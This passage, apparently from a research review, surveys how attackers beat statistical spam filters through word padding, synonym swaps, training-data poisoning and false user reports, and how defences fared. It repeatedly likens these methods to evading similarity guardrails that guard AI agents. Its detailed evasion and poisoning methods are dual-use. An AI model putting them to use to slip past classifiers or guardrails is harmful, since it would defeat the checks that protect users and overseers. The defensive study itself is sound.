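| 50 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 (984 unsure) |
| 100 | 0 of 1,000 (978 unsure) | 943 of 1,000 |
| 400 | 858 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

Padding with common words needed to be only about a quarter as long as padding with random words. Wittel and Wu then trained SpamBayes on the original, unpadded message. This helped only slightly, and 735 of the 1,000 versions with 100 common words added still passed. The experiment used a single message, and one of the two filters was immune, so it provides little evidence of how widespread the weakness was.

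### Lowd and Meek's measurements

Lowd and Meek published the most thorough study, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, in 2005. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of that month. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up a weight for each word but adjusts all the weights together to classify the training mail as well as possible.

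Lowd and Meek set both filters' thresholds to give a false positive rate of 10%. That is very high, although some of the apparent errors came from users mislabelling their mail. When they briefly tried 5%, both filters were easier to beat. A stricter limit on false positives means a higher threshold, so a spammer doesn't have to lower a message's score as much to get it through.

To compare the filters, they rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. A word with a weight of −0.01 supplies 1% of that total.

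| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Adding words backfires | Adding words backfires |
| Most frequent words in ordinary English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| Quick search using test messages | 59, after 3,083 queries | 20, after 4,262 queries |
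| Thorough search using test messages | 29, after 61,982 queries | 9, after 68,987 queries |

Graham was right about random words, which made a message look more like spam because so many spammers had already been adding them. However, spammers did not need to know anybody's friends or jargon. They could compare old news articles or Usenet postings with a public archive of spam to make lists of words to add, and 112 or 149 words from these lists were enough to get spam past the filter. This did not require any queries to the filter.

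The ranges in the table come from trying word lists drawn from four collections of ordinary English. The list from news articles worked best against naive Bayes and worst against maximum entropy, while the reverse was true of the Usenet list. A spammer with no feedback would not know which list to use.

Attackers who could test messages against a filter no longer had to guess which words would get spam through. Lowd and Meek's program first found a message right at the edge of being blocked, then tried words one at a time to see which changed the verdict. It only needed to know whether the filter blocked each message. A more thorough search also ranked the words by strength. It used roughly 60,000 more queries than the quick search and needed 30 fewer added words against naive Bayes and 11 fewer against maximum entropy.

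Whether that is worth it depends on the size of the mailing. In Lowd and Meek's example, sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable to get 10 million emails past a filter, since the tests add only 1% to the mailing. If the filter protects just 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 tests may be too many, because the spammer would be sending ten for every possible victim. But for someone attacking an agent, a single success may justify many attempts.

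Maximum entropy was the better filter on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam at the same false positive rate, but it was much easier to beat with test messages. It relied heavily on a few very telling features, and the most innocent of them supplied 63% of the total a spammer needed, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter to keep its weights smaller. Attackers then needed 60% to 100% more words, but naive Bayes remained harder to beat. A guardrail's score on a fixed set of attacks could mislead a buyer in the same way, because a good score may depend on features that an attacker can easily supply.

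### Replacing the suspicious words

Adding a block of unrelated text to spam can make the message look suspicious. Spammers can avoid that problem by instead using fewer words that filters associate with spam. Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues automated this approach in 2007 in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*. Their method is the closest precedent in the spam literature for paraphrasing an attack to get it past a guardrail.

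Their program used a trained filter to find the most suspicious words in a message. It looked up each one in WordNet, a database of synonyms, and chose a replacement that the filter scored as less suspicious. Other software determined whether a word was a noun or a verb and which of its meanings fitted the sentence.

For this to work, the victims' filters must treat the same words as suspicious. To test this, Karlberger and colleagues compared three archives of spam from 2006. On average, about 80% of the 100 most frequent words in one month's spam were among the top 100 in another month, and about 94% were in the top 200. Graham's defence relied on innocent words differing from person to person, but suspicious words are much the same for everyone because everyone gets similar spam.

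They then ran 100 spam messages through two open-source filters and Gmail:

| Version of the 100 messages | Missed by SpamAssassin | Missed by DSPAM | Missed by Gmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Words with a spam probability above 80% replaced | 30 | 46 | 22 |
| Words above 60% replaced | 31 | 53 | 23 |
| Words above 60% replaced, some letters swapped for look-alikes | 32 | 56 | 23 |

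DSPAM's recall fell from 75% to 44%, while the other two lost only seven or eight percentage points. DSPAM depended mostly on its word statistics. SpamAssassin also checked links against lists of addresses known from spam, and one listed link could add more than 10 points to a message's score when 5 were enough to block it. Rewording a message did not change where its link led. It did weaken the part of SpamAssassin that scored words, which gave its highest spam score to 30% of the messages before the replacement and only 2% afterwards.

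The test somewhat favored the attacker. Karlberger and colleagues stopped SpamAssassin from learning during the test, so it could not adapt to the new vocabulary. They also removed every header except the subject line, and Graham had found that the headers held much of the evidence that identified typical spam.

The replacements often read badly. WordNet gave "nexus" for "link" and "locomote" for "go", and in one advertisement "weight loss results" became "weight passing results". Brand names had no synonyms. Karlberger and colleagues suggested that a person could pick the versions that sounded acceptable. Each message had an average of 992 possible variations to choose from, which would also have helped against filters that match copies.

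Synonyms should have similar embeddings, so swapping single words should work less well against a similarity guardrail than it did against DSPAM. But an attacker can now use a language model to reword whole sentences without making them clumsy.

### Scoring parts of a message separately

Good-word attacks work because the filter adds the spammer's offer and the innocent padding into one total. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, tried dividing each message into parts and treating it as spam if any part was spam. Researchers call this multiple-instance learning. If part *j* has probability *p*ⱼ of being spam, the probability for the whole message is

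$$1-\prod_j(1-p_j)$$

In an invented example, a message contains an offer that scores 0.95 and padding that scores 0.05. If the filter adds their weights together, they cancel out and the message scores 0.5. If it scores them separately, the result is 1 − 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.95, so the padding makes almost no difference.

When the probabilities are equal, this is the formula for the false positive rate of a growing blocklist. Here too, more parts mean more false positives unless training or a higher threshold compensates.

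Jorgensen and colleagues used 36,674 emails from a public collection, sorted by date. They trained each filter on one batch and tested it on the next, after adding up to 500 innocent words to half of the spam. They compared several ways of dividing a message. One cut it in the middle, another grouped its words as spammy, neutral or innocent regardless of position, and two more compared it with an average spam message and an average legitimate one.

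| Filter | Recall with no added words | Recall with 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, whole message | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Logistic regression, whole message | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Message cut in half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Comparison with averages, first version | 93.8% | 60.7% |
| Comparison with averages, second version | 97.4% | 56.5% |
| Words grouped by type | 96.3% | 92.7% |

Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter is the same as logistic regression when there are only two classes. Since half of the spam had no padding, a filter that missed every padded message and caught the rest would have a recall of about 50%. Jorgensen and colleagues kept precision (the share of blocked messages that are spam) at 90%, which can require moving the threshold as the attack gets stronger, so their figures are not quite a comparison at a fixed threshold.

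Grouping words by type worked far better than cutting the message in half, because the innocent words went into their own group and left the spammy group unchanged. Its recall on unpadded mail was about two percentage points lower than that of logistic regression. A spammer can easily defeat the method of cutting messages in half by spreading the innocent words throughout the text. When Jorgensen and colleagues tried this, that method's recall dropped further, from 67.3% to 50.6%.

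The position of padding also mattered in another test. One filter classified messages by how well they compressed alongside known spam. By default it read only the first 2,500 bytes, which probably cut off much of the padding at the end. When it read 10,000 bytes, its recall under attack fell to 62.7%.

Jorgensen and colleagues also imagined a spammer who knew which words the filter used and added every innocent one to every message. Logistic regression then caught 5.7% of spam. A filter that grouped words by type still caught 74.3%, but the researchers considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes because the best one's precision had also dropped to 77.2%.

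### Forbidding negative weights

The most direct remedy is to stop innocent words from counting at all. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained filters whose weights could not go below zero. Such a filter blocks a message if

$$\sum_i w_ix_i\ge T,\qquad w_i\ge0$$

where *x*ᵢ is 1 if the message contains word *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and *T* is a threshold set in training. An added word either raises the sum or leaves it unchanged. No amount of padding can bring a blocked message below the threshold, even if the spammer knows every weight.

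Fleshman and colleagues compared ordinary and non-negative filters on two public collections, giving the attacker full knowledge of both types of filter. Adding seven words got all the spam past the ordinary filter on the 2006 collection, and adding four was enough on the 2007 collection. Adding words got no spam past the non-negative filters.

| Collection and filter | Accuracy with no attack | Precision | Recall |
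|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, ordinary | 96.5% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| 2006, non-negative | 82.6% | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| 2007, ordinary | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2007, non-negative | 93.6% | 96.2% | 94.0% |

This protection raised the filter's error rate on the 2006 mail from 3.5% to 17.4%. If the test messages had the same mix of spam and legitimate mail as the full collections, the non-negative filters blocked about 15% of legitimate email in the 2006 test and 7% in the 2007 test. Few people would accept that in a mailbox. A filter that ignores signs of innocence can't distinguish a receipt from an advertisement when both mention money.

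Jorgensen and colleagues had found the same trade-off. When they discarded the neutral and innocent words, their filter became immune to padding, but its recall could not exceed 75.7%. Fleshman and colleagues mention a gentler approach that Kolcz and Teo proposed in 2009. It keeps the words' weights as even as possible so that a spammer has to change many words instead of a few. That approach was ineffective in a later test on malicious software.

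Fleshman and colleagues acknowledged that their guarantee does not cover words that the spammer removes or rewrites, but argued that it was still useful because it forces the spammer to do more work than pasting in a list. That was a fair point in 2018, but language models have since made rewriting easy. The guarantee also does not apply to an ordinary similarity guardrail, because added text changes the whole embedding and can move it away from the entry it resembled.

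### Retraining on the attack

Lowd and Meek had rejected other defences before settling on retraining. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer could find ordinary paragraphs that contain the same words, or generate sentences around them. It could also give deliberately unreliable answers to confuse people testing it, but the testers could repeat each test and average the results, and real users would suffer from the extra mistakes.

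Retraining was the only effective defence Lowd and Meek found. They split their test mail into two sets of 5,000 messages and disguised the spam in both. A program added random words from a list of 1,000 to each spam message, stopping when the message got through or after 100 words. They then retrained the filters on one disguised set and tested them on the other.

| Filter | Words from | Loss of blocked spam before retraining | After retraining |
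|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Quick search | 62.5% | None |
| Naive Bayes | Thorough search | 87.2% | None |
| Maximum entropy | Quick search | 99.8% | None |
| Maximum entropy | Thorough search | 99.9% | 0.15% |

The retrained filters performed about as well as they had before the attack, and in some cases slightly better. They also did as well as before on undisguised spam. Lowd and Meek got this result by duplicating the new examples to give them more influence. They chose the number of copies that worked best on the test data, so the results look a little better than they would have been in practice.

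A much bigger limitation is that the disguises in both sets came from the same list of 1,000 words. The experiment shows that a filter can learn to ignore a list it has already seen, but Lowd and Meek never searched for a fresh list to use against the retrained filter. They wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. A quick search took only a few thousand test messages, so whether a filter could retrain in time depended on how soon its provider noticed an attack and collected labelled examples.

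Jorgensen and colleagues found that adding just ten innocent words to half of the training spam made almost every filter more resistant to padding, but they warned that this works only when later spam uses the same words. They proposed separate scoring partly to avoid depending on frequent retraining.

They also noticed that once the training spam contained 30 or more of the innocent words per message, those words began to make new messages look more like spam. This helped the filters catch padded spam, but the words were on the list because they were common in legitimate email, so legitimate messages that used them would have become a little more likely to end up in the spam folder.

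## 2004 to 2018: Corrupting what the filter learns

A filter can recover from added words by retraining on new spam. But anyone who sends it mail supplies some of its training examples, and can choose ones that make it learn the wrong thing, which is known as poisoning.

According to Graham-Cumming's 2006 article for Virus Bulletin, Stern, Mason and Shepherd measured the effect in 2004 by adding common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. Its precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. The common words had begun to count as signs of spam, so the filter blocked more legitimate mail. As a remedy, they suggested moving a word's score towards neutral if an outsider could easily guess the word.

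### Classifying the attacks

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) classifies attacks on learning systems by three properties. The first is the attacker's influence. In a causative attack, the attacker changes the training data, while in an exploratory attack, the attacker only sends messages to a trained filter, perhaps watching which ones get through. The second is the kind of error the attacker wants. An integrity attack gets spam delivered, and an availability attack gets legitimate mail blocked. The third is whether the attack is targeted at a particular message or indiscriminate, although many attacks fall in between.

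These choices give eight classes. Here are examples for the first two properties:

| | Integrity: spam gets through | Availability: legitimate mail gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Send harmless mail containing the words of a future advertisement | Send spam full of ordinary words |
| Exploratory | Pad or reword an advertisement | Send spam in the victim's name, so that bounces and angry replies bury the victim's real mail |

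Good-word attacks and synonym swaps are exploratory integrity attacks. As an example of a causative integrity attack, Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends a harmless message: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both contain the same set of words, so a filter that ignores word order treats them as identical. Training the filter on the harmless message as legitimate makes it more likely to let the advertisement through. The spammer has to get the harmless message into the training data before the campaign starts, and the attack may fail for words that are very strong signs of spam, such as "Viagra".

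A filter that never retrains is immune to causative attacks, but spammers learn to get around it, as they did at Hotmail.

### How SpamBayes scores a word

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) tested causative availability attacks on SpamBayes, the filter that Wittel and Wu had beaten with common words. The paper assumed that an organisation retrains one filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on all its users' mail. The attacker could write the body of a message but had little control over its headers. The filter always learned the attacker's messages as spam, so the attack didn't depend on mislabelled mail.

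Like Graham's filter, SpamBayes gives each word a score from 0 for ham to 1 for spam. If *N*ₛ(*w*) of the *N*ₛ spam messages and *N*ₕ(*w*) of the *N*ₕ legitimate messages contain the word *w*, its raw score is

$$P(w)=\frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S+N_H(w)/N_H}$$

Because a word seen only once or twice is weak evidence, SpamBayes mixes the raw score with a default value *x*:

$$f(w)=\frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x+\frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P(w)$$

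Here *N*(*w*) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and *s* sets how much evidence it takes to outweigh the default. SpamBayes then combines the scores of up to 150 of a message's most informative words into a message score from 0 to 1. By default, it labels a message ham if the score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

Suppose that a filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and that an attacker then sends 101 messages which all contain the three words in this invented example:

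| Word | Legitimate messages with the word | Spam with the word | Raw score before | Raw score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| quarterly | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| turbine | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

All three words were equally strong signs of ham before the attack. "Meeting" is still a sign of ham because it appeared in so many of the legitimate messages used to train the filter, but "turbine" is now a sign of spam. "Quarterly" no longer counts, since SpamBayes ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6. Rare words are the easiest to poison, which weakens Graham's argument that the jargon of a person's job would protect their mail. The attacker doesn't need to know which jargon matters if the attack messages contain nearly every word.

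### The dictionary attack

In a dictionary attack, each message contains a whole dictionary, so retraining the filter on these messages raises the spam scores of words in legitimate mail. Once the filter has sent enough legitimate mail to the spam folder, users turn it off or search through the folder, and either way they see more spam.

Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public email collection based on messages from Enron. They then added attack messages to the training set. One version used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussions, which include slang and common misspellings, and did much more damage. With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training set, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

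The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests. Nelson and colleagues note that 204 of the Usenet messages contained about 6.4 times as many words as the entire original training set. At that rate, 101 messages contained about three times as many words as the training set, and each was more than 300 times as long as an average email. A simple limit on length would have kept them out of the training data. Spreading the same words over messages of ordinary length would have taken about 32,000 messages. Nelson and colleagues expected that shorter lists of frequent words would work almost as well, but they did not test how short the lists could be.

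Some loss is unavoidable when an attacker controls training data. Barreno and colleagues cite a general result by Kearns and Li (1993). If an attacker has full control over a share β of the examples, no learning method can be relied on to keep its error rate down to ε when

$$\beta\ge\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

If an attacker controls 1% of the training examples, no learner can therefore guarantee 1% error. Losing 36% of legitimate mail is far worse, so this general limit doesn't explain most of the damage. SpamBayes was especially vulnerable because a single message could change its scores for 90,000 words.

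### The focused attack

A focused attack is meant to stop one particular email. In Nelson and colleagues' example, a contractor wants to keep a competitor's bid from reaching a client, so it sends the client spam containing words the bid will probably use, such as the names of the competitor's products and employees. After the client's filter retrains on these messages, it may block the bid.

The researchers picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and simulated attackers who guessed different shares of the words in each email. The filter had learned from 5,000 messages, and the attacker added 300 more. (The paper gives this as 16% of the original number, but it is 6%.) When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter's verdict changed for 60% of the targets. When the attacker guessed half the words but added only 100 messages, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

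A partial guess can succeed because the guessed words' spam scores rise much more than the other words' scores fall. Every attack message adds to a guessed word's count in spam. It affects the other words only by increasing the total number of spam messages, which slightly lowers the share of spam that contains them. The percentages are rough because there were only 20 targets. Still, the attack is more realistic than the dictionary attack because its messages can be short.

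### Testing each message before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. Before the filter learns from a new message *Q*, the defender measures how much harm learning from it would do. The defender draws a small training set *T* of 20 messages and a validation set *V* of 50 from the existing mail, trains one filter on *T* alone and another on *T* plus *Q*, and compares their mistakes on *V*. After doing this five times with fresh samples, the defender takes the average:

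$$\text{harm}(Q)=\frac15\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big[\text{errors}(T_k+Q,\,V_k)-\text{errors}(T_k,\,V_k)\big]$$

If the harm is too great, the filter doesn't train on *Q*.

The test used 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, each repeated 15 times. Every dictionary message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate emails by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25 in the validation set. No ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught all the attack messages without rejecting any ordinary spam. However, the filter was trained on only 20 messages, so one extra message had a lot of influence, and Nelson and colleagues called the experiment preliminary.

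RONI failed against focused attacks. A dictionary message distorts the scores of words found in all sorts of mail, so the damage shows up in any sample of old messages. A focused message distorts only the scores of words that matter to an email that hasn't arrived yet. If the old messages seldom use those words, the filter makes no more mistakes on the old messages than before, and the attack message looks harmless. An operator who checks a proposed blocklist entry against a store of past legitimate prompts would likewise miss its effect on new kinds of legitimate request.

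### Moving the thresholds

The other defence left the poisoned messages in the training data and adjusted the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as ham, so spam may still score higher than ham even if both now exceed the old thresholds. Nelson and colleagues trained a filter on half of the mail and used it to score the other half. For each possible threshold *t*, they calculated

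$$g(t)=\frac{\text{spam scoring below }t}{\text{spam scoring below }t+\text{ham scoring above }t}$$

*g* is the proportion of spam among the messages on the wrong side of a threshold *t*. In one version, the lower threshold was set where *g* was 5% and the upper one where it was 95%. The filter would then label very little spam as ham or ham as spam.

With the new thresholds, SpamBayes never classified legitimate mail as spam and labelled only a moderate amount of it as unsure. But it also labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up just 1% of the training set. The attack had mixed the scores together so much that a threshold high enough to avoid classifying legitimate mail as spam also missed the spam. Nelson and colleagues describe both defences as successful in their conclusion, but also point out that a filter saves its users no time if it labels everything as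 unsure.

### Was poisoning practical?

Two years before these experiments, Graham-Cumming had asked in Virus Bulletin whether Bayesian poisoning existed. He reviewed published tests and added a new one, in which the attacker tried to get spam delivered by weakening every sign of spam at once. If an attacker sends huge numbers of spam messages that each contain one meaningless word, every real spam word appears in a smaller share of all spam and counts for less.

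Graham-Cumming ran 3,417 spam and 6,658 legitimate messages through a filter that retrained on every message, using its own verdicts as labels. The filter caught 99.8% of the spam. When Graham-Cumming added up to 100 one-word messages for each real spam message, it caught less than 97%. The attacker had to send 341,700 extra messages to get 101 more spam messages delivered, or about 3,400 for each one. The filter also became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. Deleting rare words from the filter's database would have defeated the attack, and so would preventing the filter from training on its own verdicts.

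The article concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". That was fair for the attacks it covered, but Nelson and colleagues later showed that an attacker who wanted to cause false positives needed far fewer messages. Neither study showed that spammers were poisoning filters on purpose. Padded spam was common, and some of it must have ended up in training data, but its senders may only have wanted those messages delivered.

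### False "not spam" reports

The clearest field evidence concerns another source of training data: users of large webmail providers, who can report spam in their inboxes and rescue legitimate mail from their spam folders. *The War Against Spam*, by Google employees Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, explains that Gmail's reputation scores and learned rules relied heavily on these reports. Many users never made any, and many rarely checked their spam folders, while spammers were creating accounts by the thousand.

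Honest "not spam" reports are therefore scarce. In data from Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor's *Trusting Spam Reporters* (2009), users of a large email provider made about 1.5 million "spam" reports a day but only 30,000 "not spam" reports. A spammer with many accounts could produce a large share of the "not spam" reports.

Microsoft accused a spammer of doing this in June 2010, when it sued Boris Mizhen and several companies. It alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). According to the complaint, as reported in Online Media Daily's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*, the accounts moved up to 200,000 messages a day from junk folders to inboxes. An associate of Mizhen then allegedly told Microsoft that the statistics proved the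 messages weren't spam, and Microsoft unblocked them. If the complaint is accurate, the false reports misled Microsoft's staff as well as its software. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010) advised developers of filters that learn from user reports to keep the case in mind.

These were allegations against one group, but researchers soon found the practice on a large scale. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) examined four months of reports at a large webmail provider. Spammers were using bots to control hijacked accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which let the computers sending it continue for longer. By looking for clusters of accounts, the researchers found 1.1 million that were potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

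Mike Hearn, who had worked on Gmail's abuse team, describes the same problem in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* (2014). A filter that depends on user reports needs many users, so accounts have to be free, and spammers can then open accounts and vote for their own mail. "This is not a theoretical problem," Hearn wrote. Google responded by making bulk sign-ups harder, and the black-market price of 1,000 Gmail accounts rose from about $25 to about $100, while 1,000 Hotmail accounts cost $10. At the higher price, 10,000 false voters would still cost only $1,000.

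Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. People also reported legitimate senders and content, for revenge or to hurt a competitor.

### Limiting the influence of false reporters

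When people share a spam filter, a false report from one of them affects everyone who uses it. In *A Study of Attacks on Collaborative Spam Filter*, Fan (2010) simulated false reporters on a shared version of Bogofilter, which scores words much as SpamBayes does, and concluded that such systems were vulnerable.

Zheleva and colleagues proposed giving more weight to people whose earlier reports had proved correct. Each user has a trust score between 0 and 1. A user who is among the first to report a message that turns out to be spam gains a share α of the distance to 1, at most once per period, such as a day. A user who reports known spam as "not spam" loses a share β of their score every time. After *n* days with a correct report and no false ones, a new user's trust is

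$$1-(1-\alpha)^n$$

With α = 0.1, reaching a trust score of 0.9 takes 22 such days. If β = 0.9, a single false report cuts the score to 0.09, and getting back to 0.9 takes another three weeks.

Zheleva and colleagues simulated 1,000 users, 15% of them malicious. The malicious users made half of each day's reports and told the truth 30% of the time to gain trust. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the trusted group excluded all of them, but also 22% of the honest users. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, every honest user got in, but 14% of the group was malicious. Attackers who told the truth more often could get in even under the stricter first settings, though they made up less than 20% of the trusted group if they held only a small share of all accounts. These results are encouraging, but they rest on invented attacker behaviour. The system had never been in use, so nobody in the real data was trying to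 game it.

Bursztein recommends simpler defenses. A provider can cap the number of training examples that each user or internet address contributes. It can run a new filter alongside the old one on the same traffic and check for suspicious differences in their results. It can also refuse to release a filter that makes mistakes on a "golden" set of known attacks and normal messages. Like RONI, this last check detects damage only to the kinds of message in its test set.

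### How well the experiments match the field record

Nelson and colleagues correctly assumed that attackers could get their own examples into a filter's training data. Field evidence shows that spammers also controlled the labels. The researchers had excluded false "not spam" labels from their experiments, although they expected such labels to allow more powerful attacks.

However, spammers targeting Hotmail and Gmail were mostly trying to get their own mail delivered, while Nelson and colleagues studied ways to block legitimate mail. Money probably explains much of the difference. A dictionary attack that makes people turn off a filter helps every spammer, but only the spammer who runs it pays for it. False votes for a spammer's own mail benefit mainly that spammer.

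The size of the effect is also uncertain. Ramachandran and colleagues counted accounts and Bursztein counted attempts, but neither measured how much additional spam reached inboxes. Microsoft's complaint describes a successful attack, but even then someone had to persuade the company to unblock the mail. No comparable field evidence exists for dictionary attacks as strong as those Nelson and colleagues tested. Focused attacks are harder to rule out because a client who never sees a competitor's bid may have no reason to look for it in the spam folder.

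## 2006 to 2012: What spammers paid and earned

Most spammers wanted money, so they cared about how much income a filter took away. A filter that blocks 99% of spam can still leave inboxes full if spammers can afford to send a hundred times as much. But a filter can let some spam through and still put spammers out of business if the few messages that arrive don't earn enough to cover the cost of sending them all.

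### The spammer's balance

Suppose a spammer sends *N* messages. A share *d* of them reach inboxes, a share *r* of those lead to a purchase, and each purchase earns the spammer *m*. Sending costs *c* per message, and getting around filters costs *E* for the whole campaign. Then

$$\text{profit}=N(d\,r\,m-c)-E$$

A better filter lowers *d*, and therefore the income per message, without changing the cost of sending. Unlike the cost of sending, the cost of evasion depends little on volume. Once a spammer has a program that disguises messages well enough, using it on a billion messages costs hardly more than using it on a million.

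Sending spam was far cheaper than advertising by post. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) cites a retail price of just under $80 per million messages, and MIT CSAIL's lecture notes, *The economics of spam*, give $60. Postal advertising cost at least $250 per thousand items, about 3,000 times the *Spamalytics* price per message.

Spammers could pay so little because they used other people's computers. Specialists infected home computers with malware, joined them into networks called botnets, and rented them out. Around 2007, at least one operator charged $3 per computer per month. The Mega-D botnet had about 35,000 computers and could send 10 billion messages a day. At that rate, renting them all would cost $105,000 a month, or 35 cents per million messages at full capacity. The retail price was much higher, presumably because the seller also had to supply addresses and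 software, replace blocked machines and make a profit.

Sending the few thousand test messages in Lowd and Meek's quick search would have cost about 30 cents at $80 per million. The main expense in evading filters was the work of skilled programmers.

The hardest number to find was *r*, the share of people who buy. One early figure comes from the case of Howard Carmack, the "Buffalo Spammer." ClickZ's *Spam Economics* reports that he sent 10 million emails for a herbal stimulant and made 36 sales, earning $10 on each. That is $36 per million messages, less than the later retail price of sending them.

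### Inside the Storm botnet

Kanich and colleagues measured how people responded to spam by joining the Storm botnet. Some of the infected computers in Storm sent the spam, while others, called proxies, passed them instructions from the operators' servers. In the spring of 2008, the researchers ran eight proxies and altered the instructions passing through them so that some of the spam linked to websites they had built to look like the ones Storm advertised.

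One site was a copy of an online pharmacy. It recorded what visitors put in their shopping baskets and showed an error message when they tried to check out. The other imitated a site that tricked people into installing Storm by telling them they needed a program to view a postcard, but it offered a harmless program that reported back when run. The researchers also filtered out visits from automated programs, such as those security companies use to inspect links in spam.

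| | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool postcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Attempted purchases or programs run | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Messages sent per success | 12.4 million | 265,000 | 178,000 |

The 28 attempted purchases came to $2,731.88 over 26 days. Kanich and colleagues estimated that their proxies handled about 1.5% of Storm's traffic, so the whole campaign might have taken in about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when it was active. Sending continuously for a year at the higher rate would bring in $3.5 million. That was substantial revenue, but far less than the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that one IBM employee had attributed to Storm.

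These figures are rough. With only 28 sales, chance could easily have made the number 19 or 40, and some of the buyers' cards might have been declined. The researchers warned against applying their rates to other campaigns.

Even so, the gap between spammers' income and the retail cost of sending is too wide to be due to chance. At $80 per million messages, each sale required about $990 worth of spam. Spammers usually worked on commission for an online store, and a 50% commission on an average purchase was about $49. A spammer paying the retail price would therefore have lost about $940 per sale.

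Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably advertising the pharmacy themselves, because the pharmacy campaign and the campaigns to infect more computers targeted nearly the same mix of email providers, and the mailing lists for both included addresses that Storm had copied from infected computers. If the operators were advertising it themselves, their main expense was labour, which the researchers put at the wages of two or three good programmers. The researchers suspected that profits were thin enough for new defences to hurt the business.

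### Who was still receiving the spam

The researchers also had Storm send its spam to test accounts. About 1 in 14,600 pharmacy messages reached the inbox at Gmail, 1 in 58,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' university, on a slightly lenient setting, let through 1 in 760.

If every mailbox had been as well protected as Gmail's, only about 24,000 of the 348 million messages would have reached an inbox, and nearly half of those would have had to bring a visitor to the website. That is implausible, so most visitors must have had weaker filters or found the message in their spam folder. Kanich and colleagues did find many small mail domains that seemed to have no effective protection. The response rate was lowest in the United States and highest in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria. The researchers attributed this mostly to differences in filtering and in users'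 knowledge of spam, since relative interest in drugs and postcards was much the same across countries.

A provider with an almost perfect filter could therefore still receive huge amounts of spam, because sending to its users cost almost nothing and sales elsewhere paid for the campaign.

### What a better filter takes away

The Storm figures can be used to estimate how much a better filter would have cost the spammer. Nobody knows what share of all messages reached inboxes, so suppose filters missed 10% of those that mail servers accepted. Suppose also the spammer kept half of each sale and paid 35 cents per million messages, the botnet rental figure above.

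| | Filters miss 10% | Filters miss 1% | Filters miss 1%, spammer sends ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 348 million | 348 million | 3,476 million |
| Messages in inboxes | 8.3 million | 0.8 million | 8.3 million |
| Sales | 28 | 2.8 | 28 |
| Spammer's income | $1,366 | $137 | $1,366 |
| Cost of sending | $122 | $122 | $1,217 |
| Profit before evasion costs | $1,244 | $15 | $149 |

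Reducing the miss rate from 10% to 1% cuts income by 90% and profit by almost 99%. The spammer can make up the lost sales by sending ten times as many messages. People then see as much spam as before, but the spammer makes only about an eighth of the old profit. The real profit would probably be even lower, because extra messages would go to people who had already ignored earlier ones. Storm was already sending its 348 million pharmacy messages to just 214 million different addresses.

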